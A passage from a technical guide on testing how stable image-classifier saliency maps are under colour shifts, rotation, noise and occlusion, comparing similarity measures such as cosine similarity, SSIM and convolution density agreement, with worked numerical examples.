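imgaug lets hue wrap around at the end of its range but clips saturation. A vivid pixel can't become more vivid, and lowering the saturation enough turns pale colours grey, after which their hue is lost. Grey pixels cause trouble in the other direction too. They have no hue, but software commonly stores it as 0, which stands for red. Adding 70 to the saturation of a light grey (200, 200, 200) turns it into a pink of about (200, 145, 145). A hue shift, on the other hand, leaves grey pixels as they are. On a black-and-white X-ray, a hue test would produce a perfect score without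 testing anything.

### Rotation

The interpolation used in rotation averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine detail, including noise. Averaging four independent noise values with equal weights halves their standard deviation, so a test that combines rotation and noise should rotate the image before adding the noise. The same order occurs in a tilted camera, because the image is already rotated when the sensor adds noise.

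Rotation also leaves empty corners. Tětková and Hansen filled them with black after preliminary experiments showed a negligible difference between kinds of padding. This result may not hold for other images. Di Salvo and colleagues list black corners among the typical artefacts of skin photographs, because the instrument can produce them. If black corners were more common with one diagnosis, a classifier could have learned to use them, and the padding would then add evidence for that diagnosis.

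Rotating a larger image and then cropping it can sometimes avoid the need for padding. Kanamugire and Djoumessi resize their images to 256 × 256 pixels, then crop to the central 224 × 224. Rotating between those two steps would keep the corners filled for turns of up to almost 9 degrees. A turn of 18 degrees would need an image of about 282 × 282 pixels before cropping.

The tester has to line up the maps before comparing them. Tětková and Hansen rotate the original map to match the rotated photograph, rather than rotating the new map back. They then mask any part that isn't in both images and compare the rest. For a square image, the shared area shrinks to about 83% at 45 degrees, so scores at different angles come from slightly different regions. The largest circle that fits inside the square covers only 79% of its area but contains the same part of the scene at every angle.

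A mask can also hide a failure. If a map put 40% of its attribution on the black padding in the corners and spread the remaining 60% exactly as before, its correlation with the original map would be perfect after masking. Recording the share of attribution that falls on the padding would expose the problem.

### How strong to make the change

Tětková and Hansen set the strength by widening each range until the average probability of the target class had fallen by at least 10% at one end. The ranges in the table are for one ResNet50, a common type of convolutional network, which they had trained with heavy data augmentation. Kanamugire and Djoumessi chose fixed levels in advance.

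| Perturbation | Range or levels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±95 on a scale of 0 to 255 | Tětková and Hansen |
| Hue | ±30 in imgaug's units | Tětková and Hansen |
| Saturation | ±70 on a scale of 0 to 255 | Tětková and Hansen |
| Rotation | ±18 degrees | Tětková and Hansen |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 | Kanamugire and Djoumessi |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30% of pixels | Kanamugire and Djoumessi |

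Setting each perturbation's range by its effect on the classifier makes different perturbations roughly comparable. Turning the photograph by 18 degrees and changing its brightness by 95 reduced this network's confidence by similar amounts, at least at the worse end of each range. If the map deteriorates much more under rotation, then rotation affects the map more than brightness does, relative to their effects on the model. However, an average fall of 10% could mean that every image lost a tenth of its probability or that one image in ten lost nearly all of it. In the second case, a change in the map is reasonable for those images.

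The same rule makes it harder to compare two classifiers. Suppose their maps are equally stable at every angle, but one classifier tolerates rotations of up to 18 degrees and the other up to 36. The more robust classifier's maps are tested at larger rotations, so their average score is lower.

Fixed levels give every classifier the same altered images, and a tester can match them to the conditions that a particular camera or scanner produces. Di Salvo and colleagues define five levels for each corruption and dataset, and Repetto and colleagues adopt their default settings for speckle noise, reduced contrast and JPEG compression. But the same level can be mild for one network and destructive for another. At σ = 0.50, Kanamugire and Djoumessi's ResNet-18 still classified 73% of the images correctly, while their EfficientNet-B0 classified 51% correctly, about the same as guessing between two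 classes.

Numbered levels also mean different things in different collections. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that robustness benchmarks choose levels to stress models, whereas image-quality studies choose steps that people can tell apart. *MNIST-C* (2019) uses levels chosen to lower the accuracy of digit classifiers while keeping the digits recognisable. These levels suit a test of models but may be too strong for a test of saliency maps, which needs many cases in which the prediction holds. *SwordBench* (2026) omits the highest of the five levels in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted photographs, because it often hides the object.

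Daroya and colleagues drew the changes at random from a policy designed for training. Each draw picked one kind of change and one of 61 evenly spaced strengths, unless the change had a fixed size, as mirroring does. They removed changes they considered unnatural, such as shearing. They trained the classifier on the same kinds of change because, they argued, it is hard to say what a map should do when an altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. The resulting average therefore describes how maps behave under familiar kinds of change, and is of little use for predicting how they would behave on images from a new scanner that differ in some other way. It also combines mild and strong changes, which the tester can separate by sorting the results by strength, as Daroya and colleagues did.

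I would usually use fixed steps and mark where each curve shows that the probability has fallen by 10%. This keeps the comparison between classifiers fair and still shows how much change each one tolerates.

### Control measurements

A score of 0.6 under rotation is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect method and chance would each score. Interpolation by the software can alone keep a perfect method below 1. To estimate this effect, the tester can rotate the original map by the test angle, rotate it back and compare the result with the original. Any loss comes from the software, because this check doesn't use the classifier.

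The loss from interpolation depends heavily on how fine the map is. If one pixel in a row has an attribution of 1 and the others 0, shifting the row by half a pixel spreads the 1 over two pixels as ½ and ½, and shifting it back gives ¼, ½ and ¼. The result has a cosine similarity of only about 0.82 with the original row. A broad, smooth patch of the kind that Grad-CAM produces would hardly change. Gradient maps often vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so a rotation test puts them at a disadvantage. Tětková and Hansen report no control for this loss, so some of the instability they found in gradient maps under rotation may come from interpolation.

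The round trip gives only an approximate ceiling. It interpolates the map twice, while the actual comparison does so once, so a good method may score slightly above it. It also doesn't measure how blur affects the classifier. To check that, the tester can rotate the photograph forward and back, which leaves it upright but less detailed, and then compute a new map. If this map already differs greatly from the original one, orientation isn't the main cause of the change seen under rotation.

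Rotating by exact quarter turns is another check, because it needs no interpolation and leaves no empty corners in a square image. If a map follows the image through a quarter turn but not through 10 degrees, interpolation or padding is the likely cause, provided that the classifier's probability didn't fall much either time. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) reports a result that hints at this, though it tests explanations made of concepts rather than saliency maps. Rotating images by 10 degrees changed the length of the explanations more noticeably than rotating them by 180 degrees, which also needs no interpolation. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of interpolation from other differences between the two rotations.

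For ordinary photographs, a mirror image is often the better control because it is just as exact and keeps objects upright. Tětková and Hansen, and Kanamugire and Djoumessi, all trained their classifiers on many horizontally flipped images.

To measure the overlap expected by chance, which is the lower limit, the tester compares each image's map with the map of an unrelated image, after applying the same rotation and mask as in the real test. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 image share only about 20 pixels, but real maps tend to overlap more because most subjects are near the middle. A calculation that assumes random pixels would therefore give too low a figure.

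With both limits, the tester can express a score $s$ as a share of the distance between them:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose a coarse method scores 0.60, with a chance level of 0.40 and a ceiling of 0.95, and a fine-grained method scores 0.50, with a chance level of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.70. The coarse method has the higher raw score, but it covers only 36% of the distance from chance to ceiling, while the fine-grained method covers 69%.

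## Comparing the maps and computing a score

The tester can use any of several similarity measures to compute the score $s$ that is placed between chance and ceiling, and the choice of measure can determine which explanation method looks most stable. Let $a$ be the original map and $b$ the new one, after alignment and masking. Each has $d$ pixels, with mean attributions $\bar a$ and $\bar b$.

### Comparing pixel with pixel

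Cosine similarity multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the size of each map. The Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each map's average:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} \qquad r(a,b) = \cos(a-\bar a,\; b-\bar b)$$

Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation both range from −1 to 1, and both are high when the strongest attributions fall on the same pixels. The choice between them matters when a map has a raised background. For example, between the three-pixel maps (10, 10, 11) and (11, 10, 10), the peak moves from one end to the other. The cosine similarity is still 0.997, because the shared background of 10 dominates the sum, while the Pearson correlation is −0.5.

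A single extreme pixel can dominate both measures. Suppose one pixel has an attribution of 100 in both maps, and a hundred others are randomly 1 or −1 in each map. The cosine similarity is about 0.99, although the others match only by chance.

Spearman's rank correlation avoids this by replacing each attribution with its rank before computing the Pearson correlation, so the extreme pixel counts only as the highest rank. Kendall's rank correlation compares how the two maps order each pair of pixels. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes it as the proportion of pairs that have the same order in both maps. The more common version subtracts the proportion in the opposite order, which gives a range from −1 to 1. Rank correlation counts every rank equally, which is a weakness because most pixels in many saliency maps have attributions near zero,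 and reshuffling them lowers the score even if the heatmap looks the same.

Top-$k$ overlap uses only the $k$ pixels with the highest attributions in each map. If $A$ and $B$ are these two sets, the score is

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}.$$

Tětková and Hansen used $k = 1000$, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. The measure ignores everything below the cut-off and the order of the pixels above it. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), which studies how maps change when a network stores its numbers less precisely, uses intersection over union instead. This divides the number of shared pixels by the number in at least one of the two sets, rather than by $k$. If two maps share 500 of their top 1,000 pixels, the overlap is 0.5, but the intersection over union is 500/1,500, or 0.33.

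Ties are a problem when top-$k$ overlap is used with LIME, which gives every pixel in a segment the same attribution. If the most important segment has 5,000 pixels and the software picks 1,000 of them at random each time, the selections from two identical maps will share only about 200 pixels. If it always picks the tied pixels in the same order, they will share all 1,000.

The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$, so it is 0 for identical maps and grows as they diverge. Unlike the correlations, it changes when the whole map becomes weaker. This can be a disadvantage, because attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. If noise halves that difference, a map with every attribution halved may be correct.

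### Comparing neighbourhoods

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality. It compares averages ($\mu$), variances ($\sigma^2$) and the covariance of the two maps ($\sigma_{ab}$):

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Software usually computes the formula in a small window, slides the window across the map and averages the results, as *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) describes. That paper gives the score's range as −1 to 1. Daroya and colleagues and Repetto and colleagues give it as 0 to 1, but a negative covariance can push the score below zero.

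SSIM is high when the local pattern, brightness and contrast all match. Daroya and colleagues chose it because it reflects how people perceive images. However, it can greatly overstate the similarity of sparse maps. Suppose two 224 × 224 maps are black except for one bright pixel each, and the two bright pixels are far apart. With 7 × 7 windows, only 98 of the 47,524 windows contain a bright pixel. All the others are black in both maps and score 1, so the average is about 0.998, even though the maps highlight different pixels.

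Repetto and colleagues argue that two maps should count as similar if they highlight neighbouring pixels, since these probably belong to the same feature of the image. Their convolution density agreement, $\rho$, has three stages:

1. Replace each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it, which spreads its attribution over its neighbours.
2. Divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1, like probabilities.
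3. Subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from 1.

If $P$ and $Q$ are the maps after the division and $M = (P+Q)/2$ is their average, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The result is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The logarithm must have base 2 to give this range. Some software uses natural logarithms or returns the square root of the divergence, so it's worth checking what it computes.

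### A map shifted by one pixel

Consider a 5 × 5 map with one bright pixel, and the same map with that pixel moved one place to the right:

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Measure | Identical maps | Shift of one pixel |
|---|---|---|
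| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | −0.04 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 | −0.04 |
| Top-$k$ overlap, $k = 1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 1.41 |
| SSIM, whole grid as one window | 1 | −0.03 |
| Convolution density agreement | 1 | 0.67 |

The averaging turns each bright pixel into a 3 × 3 block. The two blocks share six of their nine cells, so $\rho$ is 6/9. A shift of two pixels would give 3/9, and any larger shift would give 0, which is a narrow tolerance on an image 224 pixels wide. The earth mover's distance, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists among the measures for saliency maps, has no such cut-off. It is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, so in this example a shift of ten pixels would count ten times as much as a shift of one.

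The SSIM figure uses the conventional constants for maps scaled from 0 to 1, $0.01^2$ and $0.03^2$. Daroya and colleagues report constants of 0.01 and 0.03, which would give the same two maps a score of 0.25.

A high $\rho$ can also mean very little. If one map spreads its attribution evenly over half of a large image and the other spreads it evenly over the whole image, $\rho$ is about 0.69. The flat map contains no information about location, yet it scores slightly higher than the map shifted by one pixel. Reporting $\rho$ next to a correlation is therefore useful. If the correlation is near zero, a $\rho$ well above its chance level can mean that the highlight has moved only slightly, while a low $\rho$ means that it has moved elsewhere.

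### Scale, sign and colour channels

Multiplying one map by ten leaves the correlations, the top-$k$ overlap and $\rho$ unchanged, but it changes the Euclidean distance and SSIM. These two measures therefore need maps on a common scale. Tětková and colleagues compare dividing by the maximum with dividing by the 99th percentile, for a single map or for a whole set. Their concern was how heatmaps look, but the choice also affects scores. If a single pixel in the new map jumps to ten times the previous maximum, dividing by the maximum shrinks everything else to a tenth, and the map appears to have changed everywhere. Dividing by the 99th percentile largely avoids this, because one pixel hardly changes that percentile. Scaling each map separately also removes any change in overall strength, while using one fixed factor for all of a method's maps preserves it.

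Dividing by the maximum still doesn't make the Euclidean distance fair between methods. Suppose one map has 10,000 pixels with an attribution of 1 and another has 100, with zeros elsewhere. If every attribution falls by a tenth, the distance is 10 for the broad map and 1 for the sparse one, although the relative change is the same. When Repetto and colleagues compressed skin images as JPEGs, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored better than SmoothGrad on SSIM and $\rho$ for a ResNet50, but its Euclidean distance was more than twice as large. The difference in how widely the maps spread may explain part of this disagreement. Scaling each map to a length of 1 removes the problem. The squared distance is then $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so it contains the same information as cosine similarity.

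Attributions can be negative, meaning that a pixel counts against the class. If every attribution changes sign, the cosine similarity between the two maps is −1, but it is 1 if absolute values are taken first. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) compared the maps of a trained ResNet50 with those of a copy with random weights in its final layer, where a low similarity is desirable. The average rank correlation for gradient maps was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 without them. A stability test on absolute values may therefore give a high score that has little to do with the classifier.

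Repetto and colleagues keep only positive attributions, which $\rho$ requires because probabilities can't be negative. Evidence against the class could then move anywhere in the image without affecting the score. They add up the colour channels before removing negative values, so a pixel with channel attributions of 3, −2 and 0 ends up with 1. Removing the negatives first would give 3.

Channel pooling combines a pixel's three channel attributions, $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, into one. Tětková and colleagues compare four ways of doing this. The last column gives the results for two pixels, one with attributions (0.6, −0.6, 0) and one with (0.3, 0.3, 0.3).

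| Pooling | Formula | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{3}\sum_i R_i$ | 0 and 0.3 |
| Maximum | $\max_i R_i$ | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| Maximum absolute value | $\max_i \lvert R_i\rvert$ | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| $\ell_2$ norm | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\sum_i R_i^2}$ | 0.49 and 0.3 |

The pixel with equal channels is the more important one under mean pooling and the less important one under the other three. In their tests on barley grains, no type of pooling was best for every method. They recommend first choosing the pooling for what it means, then looking for a method that performs well with it. This seems right, because trying all four and reporting the best would favour whichever combination of pooling and method happened to hide the most change.

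### Why coarse maps score well

Each cell of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. If one such block moves by one pixel, 240 of its 256 pixels still overlap and the cosine similarity is 0.94. If a single bright pixel moves by one pixel, the similarity is 0. The shift is the same in both cases, so the difference in scores reflects the size of the highlighted region rather than the stability of the method.

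Segment-based methods have a similar advantage as long as the segments stay the same. The tester can reduce this advantage by averaging every map over the same coarse grid before comparing them. The comparison then shows whether the methods highlight the same broad regions, but loses fine detail. Rescaling the scores between chance and ceiling also helps.

### The robustness ratio

A similarity score describes the map but not the prediction. To compare the two, Tětková and Hansen divide the map's stability by the prediction's stability over the same range of perturbations. They take the two curves, one for the probability of the target class and one for the correlation between the maps, and shift each up or down so that it equals 1 for the unaltered image. They then compute the area under each curve as a share of a rectangle of height 1. For a curve $h(t)$ over strengths from $t_1$ to $t_2$,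 the stability score is

$$A(h) = \frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\big[h(t) + 1 - h(0)\big]\,dt,$$

and the robustness ratio is $A(\text{correlation})/A(\text{probability})$. Below 1, the map is less stable than the prediction by this measure.

The following numbers are invented. A tester rotates an image to five angles:

| Angle | −18° | −9° | 0° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
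| Probability, shifted up by 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of the maps | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Straight lines join the points, so the average height of the curve over each 9-degree step is the average of the values at its two ends. For the probability, these averages are 0.93, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.93, and their mean is a score of 0.955. For the correlation, they are 0.15, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.15, and their mean is 0.375. The robustness ratio is 0.375/0.955, or 0.39.

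The result depends on the range and spacing of the angles. If the tester stops at 9 degrees in each direction, the scores are 0.60 and 0.98, and the ratio rises to 0.61. If the tester uses only −18, 0 and 18 degrees, the scores are 0.55 and 0.95, and the ratio is 0.58, because the straight lines now pass well above the low correlations at 9 degrees. The maps are the same in all three calculations, so ratios from two studies are comparable only if both used the same range and steps.

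A more basic limit is that the two scores have no common unit, so a correlation of 0.5 is not necessarily as bad as a probability of 0.5. Squaring the correlation gives another common measure, the share of variance that the maps have in common, and lowers the ratio in the example from 0.39 to 0.29. The same change could move a ratio near 1 to the other side of 1. A ratio of 0.95 is therefore not good evidence that the map is less stable than the prediction, though 0.39 is still a clear sign that the map changed much more.

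Shifting the curves also means that a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.80 counts the same as one from 0.30 to 0.20, although the second fall is a third of the original probability. In their later work on grain, Tětková and colleagues shift the map's curve so that its highest point is 1, rather than setting its value for the unaltered image to 1. The two rules agree in the example but may differ when a method is random, because a map recomputed from the same image may not match the original.

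### Scores that search for the worst case

Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues define, is the largest change in the map within a distance $r$ of the image:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r}\ \lVert e(x') - e(x)\rVert$$

Maximum sensitivity resembles Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's score but doesn't divide by the change in the image. The division matters for networks with ReLUs, whose gradients can jump. If the gradient changes by 1 between two images, maximum sensitivity stays at 1 however close the images are, whereas dividing by the distance gives 1,000 for images 0.001 apart and a million for images 0.000001 apart.

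The tester estimates it by drawing random images within the radius and recomputing the map for each. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses 50 draws with $r = 0.1$ and notes that this takes very long for slow methods. It scales the maps to the same length first, because otherwise a method that gives larger numbers would look less stable. Random draws can miss the worst image, so the estimate is a lower bound. The definition also does not take the prediction into account.

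Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, bring the model in. They argue that a map should change when the model's behaviour changes, even if the label doesn't. Their relative stability scores consider only altered inputs with the same predicted class, and have the form

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\,\varepsilon\big)},$$

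where the upper division is pixel by pixel, $D$ is one of three distances and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For relative input stability, $D$ is the relative change in the input. For relative representation stability, it is the relative change in the activations of a layer inside the network, and for relative output stability, the change in the raw class scores. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map.

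Agarwal and colleagues tested these scores on tabular data about people, such as credit records. Saliency maps raise a problem that such data may not. An unimportant pixel whose attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.011 has a relative change of 10, while an important one that drops from 1 to 0.5 has a relative change of only 0.5. With tens of thousands of pixels near zero, the score mostly reflects changes in those pixels. Grad-CAM maps also contain exact zeros, for which the division is undefined. If the class scores hardly move, the denominator of relative output stability is close to zero, so the result becomes very large and $\varepsilon$ may determine its value. This happens in the case of most interest here, where the prediction holds and the map changes. A large value then correctly indicates instability, but its exact size means little. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports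 relative output stability together with SSIM.

Kiourti and colleagues take an average instead of a maximum. Their score is the mean Euclidean distance between the original map and the maps of images with nearly the same raw class score. They generate these images with a separate network trained for each original image, which took about three minutes for a chest X-ray. Their score ranked the explanation methods in the same order on well-trained and badly trained classifiers, while the rankings from an earlier sensitivity score changed. They take this as a sign that their score measures the method and not the model. The result is suggestive, but a method's stability may depend on the network, in which case a changed ranking would be correct.

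### Rewarding change when the prediction changes

Maximum sensitivity gives a perfect score to a method that always returns the same map, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. COSE, from Daroya and colleagues, prevents this by combining two averages. Consistency is the average SSIM over pairs in which the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity, which here is a good thing, is the average of 1 − SSIM over pairs in which the prediction changes. Their harmonic mean is

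$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}} \times 100\%.$$

A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 gets 0.45, below the ordinary average of 0.6, because COSE is a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower value.

Predictions can change because the image was altered or because the model was. Daroya and colleagues compared maps from copies of each classifier saved early in training with maps from the finished classifier. A method may therefore score high on sensitivity because its maps differ between a half-trained network and a trained one, rather than because they change with the image. Averaging the two kinds of pair separately would show which explanation is right. COSE also shares SSIM's weakness on sparse maps,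 whose large black areas raise consistency and lower sensitivity. However, Daroya and colleagues found similar results when they replaced SSIM with the Pearson correlation.

### What to report

A robustness ratio should appear next to the two curves it is computed from. A ratio of 0.9 can come from scores of 0.90 and 1.00, or from 0.45 and 0.50, and in the second case the model itself is unstable. The curves also show whether the map deteriorates gradually or collapses at the smallest perturbation step.

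*Unifying VXAI* calls the mean the most natural way to combine similarities over many images. But a mean correlation of 0.6 could come from a method that scores 0.6 on every image, or from one that scores 1 on 60% of them and 0 on the rest. A plot of the individual scores, or at least the median and quartiles, shows the difference. A standard error doesn't, because it measures the precision of the mean. Tětková and Hansen's standard errors are at most 0.007 for 391 images, which corresponds to a standard deviation between images of up to about 0.14.

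The order of averaging matters too. Suppose two images both have a map score of 0.4, and their prediction scores are 1.0 and 0.5. The average of their ratios is 0.6, but the ratio of their average scores is 0.53.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that a heatmap is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it, such as the baseline image, and propose a checklist for reporting them. A stability score adds further choices:

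- the channel pooling, the treatment of negative values, and the order of the two;
- the scaling factor, and whether it comes from one map or from a set;
- the similarity measure and its settings, such as $k$, the SSIM window and constants, or the base of the logarithm;
- the range and spacing of the perturbations, the number of random draws, and whether the score is their mean or their maximum;
- the rule for images whose prediction changed.

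Tětková and colleagues warn that results from separate experiments generally can't be compared without this documentation. Publishing the raw maps, before pooling and scaling, would let other researchers recompute the score with a different measure.

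## Covering patches of the image: what an occlusion test can and cannot show

Unlike noise, a colour change or a small rotation, a covering patch removes evidence, so the right response depends on what was under it. It also depends on whether researchers are covering patches to compute a saliency map, to check whether a map is faithful, or to check whether it is stable. A large fall in probability supports the map in a test of faithfulness, but it would invalidate a test of stability.

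### Sliding a patch to compute a map

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class, $f$, at each position. If $x_P$ is the image $x$ with patch $P$ covered, the drop in probability is $f(x) - f(x_P)$, and a pixel's attribution is the average drop over all the patches that cover it. Each drop is easy to interpret because it is a measured change in the model's output. For example, covering one patch might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.35.

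Patch size limits what the map can find. A small patch may cover only one of a dog's eyes, so the predicted probability hardly changes and neither eye seems to matter. A large patch covers both eyes but can't separate their effect from the nose's. It is worth running two sizes, because if a region seems to matter only with the large patch, the classifier may have had several pieces of evidence there and needed only one.

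The stride is the distance between neighbouring positions, and it sets the cost. For a square image of width $W$, a patch of width $k$ and a stride of $s$, the number of positions is

$$\left(\left\lfloor\frac{W-k}{s}\right\rfloor + 1\right)^2.$$

An occlusion test runs the classifier once for each patch position. On a 224-pixel image, a 16-pixel patch has 196 positions with a stride of 16 and 43,681 with a stride of 1. With a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8, 64 patches cover a pixel in the middle of the image but only one covers a corner pixel. Software that adds up the drops in the classifier's score instead of averaging them will therefore make the middle look important for any classifier.

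The position of the occlusion patch matters most for vision transformers. These networks cut the image into squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each square into a token, a list of numbers processed along with the square's location. A 16 × 16 patch that lines up with this grid covers one square completely and replaces its token. If the patch moves eight pixels across and eight down, it covers a quarter of each of four squares and alters all four tokens.

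How far the probability falls also depends on how confident the classifier was to begin with. Suppose a patch lowers the raw score of a class by 2 and leaves the other scores alone. A probability of 0.60 then falls to 0.17, but a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.993. The patch removed the same amount of evidence in both cases, so raw scores are better for comparing maps between images.

### Covering the highest-ranked pixels

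A faithfulness test can be applied to a finished map from any explanation method. If the map correctly identifies what the classifier used, covering the pixels with the highest attributions should change the prediction quickly. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, describe an early version by Samek and colleagues, which removes regions in the order the map ranks them and tracks the prediction. Pixel flipping does this with single pixels. IROF (iterative removal of features) divides the image into segments and removes whole segments in order of their average attribution.

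Deletion and insertion turn the resulting curve into a score. As Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, explain, deletion is the area under the probability curve as pixels disappear in order of attribution, so a low score is good. Insertion is the area under the curve as pixels appear in the same order, so a high score is good. The following probabilities are invented:

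| Share of the image covered | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attributions first | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Lowest attributions first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.28 for the upper row. Showing only the top quarter of the pixels is the same as covering the bottom three quarters, so reading the lower row from right to left gives the insertion score, 0.66. This works only if both tests use the same fill value, the content that replaces the covered pixels.

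Both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives two regions attributions of 0.90 and 0.05 scores the same as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The two scores can also disagree, because maps that pick out important individual pixels do better on deletion, while maps with cohesive regions do better on insertion. In the averages that Valois and colleagues report, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of four methods.

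A good score on images like the training data may not carry over to other images. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examined methods that explain a prediction by selecting a small set of regions. The methods' insertion and deletion results worsened by up to 40% when the images came from a different source than the training data, such as another collection of bird photographs.

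### Covering a region with low attributions

To test stability, the tester covers a region that the map marks as unimportant and checks whether the rest of the map changes. It makes sense to choose a region with low total absolute attribution, because in a plain sum, large positive and negative values could cancel out and make an important region look unimportant.

The comparison should leave out the covered pixels. Their content has changed, so their attributions may change too. If $m$ is an array with 0 under the patch and 1 elsewhere, the stability score is

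$$s\big(m\odot e(x),\; m\odot e(x_P)\big),$$

with any of the similarity measures in place of $s$. A margin around the patch should also be 0, because the patch creates new edges and a coarse map can't separate them from their surroundings. For a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map, the margin should be at least one cell, or 16 pixels. The tester should still record how much attribution falls on the patch itself. A blank square contains no evidence about a dog, so a high share there suggests that the classifier is reacting to the square.

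Even outside the patch, the map should sometimes change. Suppose a classifier's score is $f = \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ measure the evidence in two regions, for example two dogs in the same photograph. Let $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, and let covering a region set its evidence to zero. An occlusion map gives each region the fall in the score when that region disappears:

| Already covered | Score | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
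|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0.8 | not compared | 0.8 |
| $b$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | not compared |

Covering $a$ correctly moves the importance to $b$, because the classifier now depends entirely on $b$. A gradient map changes in the same way, with the full gradient on $a$ before $a$ is covered and on $b$ afterwards.

The bottom row is a harder case for a stability test. Region $b$ had an attribution of zero and covering it left the score at 0.9, yet the attribution of $a$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The new map is again correct, because $b$ was a backup for $a$ and is now covered. Covering $b$ can even change how regions outside the patch rank. If a separate region $c$ adds 0.3 to the score, then $c$ matters more than $a$ at first and less than $a$ once the patch covers $b$. A gradient map would not change at all here, so the test would rate it as perfectly stable.

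A changed map is evidence of instability only if the covered region wasn't redundant with another region. The tester can check this by covering regions together. Suppose covering $a$ alone lowers the score by 0.1 and covering $b$ alone does nothing, but covering both lowers it by 0.9. When the joint fall is much larger than the sum of the separate falls, the regions are redundant and the change in the map is justified.

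### Random patches as a control

All of these uses share a weakness. In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog". The tester covers the region with the highest attributions with a blurred copy of itself, and the probability falls to 0.35. Covering random patches of the same size in the same way gives 0.82 on average. Covering the top region therefore lowers the probability by 0.55, compared with an average of only 0.08 for random patches, so the top region matters.

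Now suppose the tester uses black patches instead. Covering the top region again gives 0.35, a fall of 0.55, but covering random regions gives 0.50, a fall of 0.40. Much of the fall therefore comes from the patch itself, and only the remaining 0.15 is evidence for the map.

The subtraction is rough because it assumes that a patch disturbs the classifier equally everywhere, and because some random patches will land on the dog. The spread of the random results matters as much as their average. If random patches give anything from 0.30 to 0.90, the top region's 0.35 isn't remarkable. If the tester tries 99 random patches and none gives a result as low as 0.35, the top region ranks first out of 100.

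### Missingness bias

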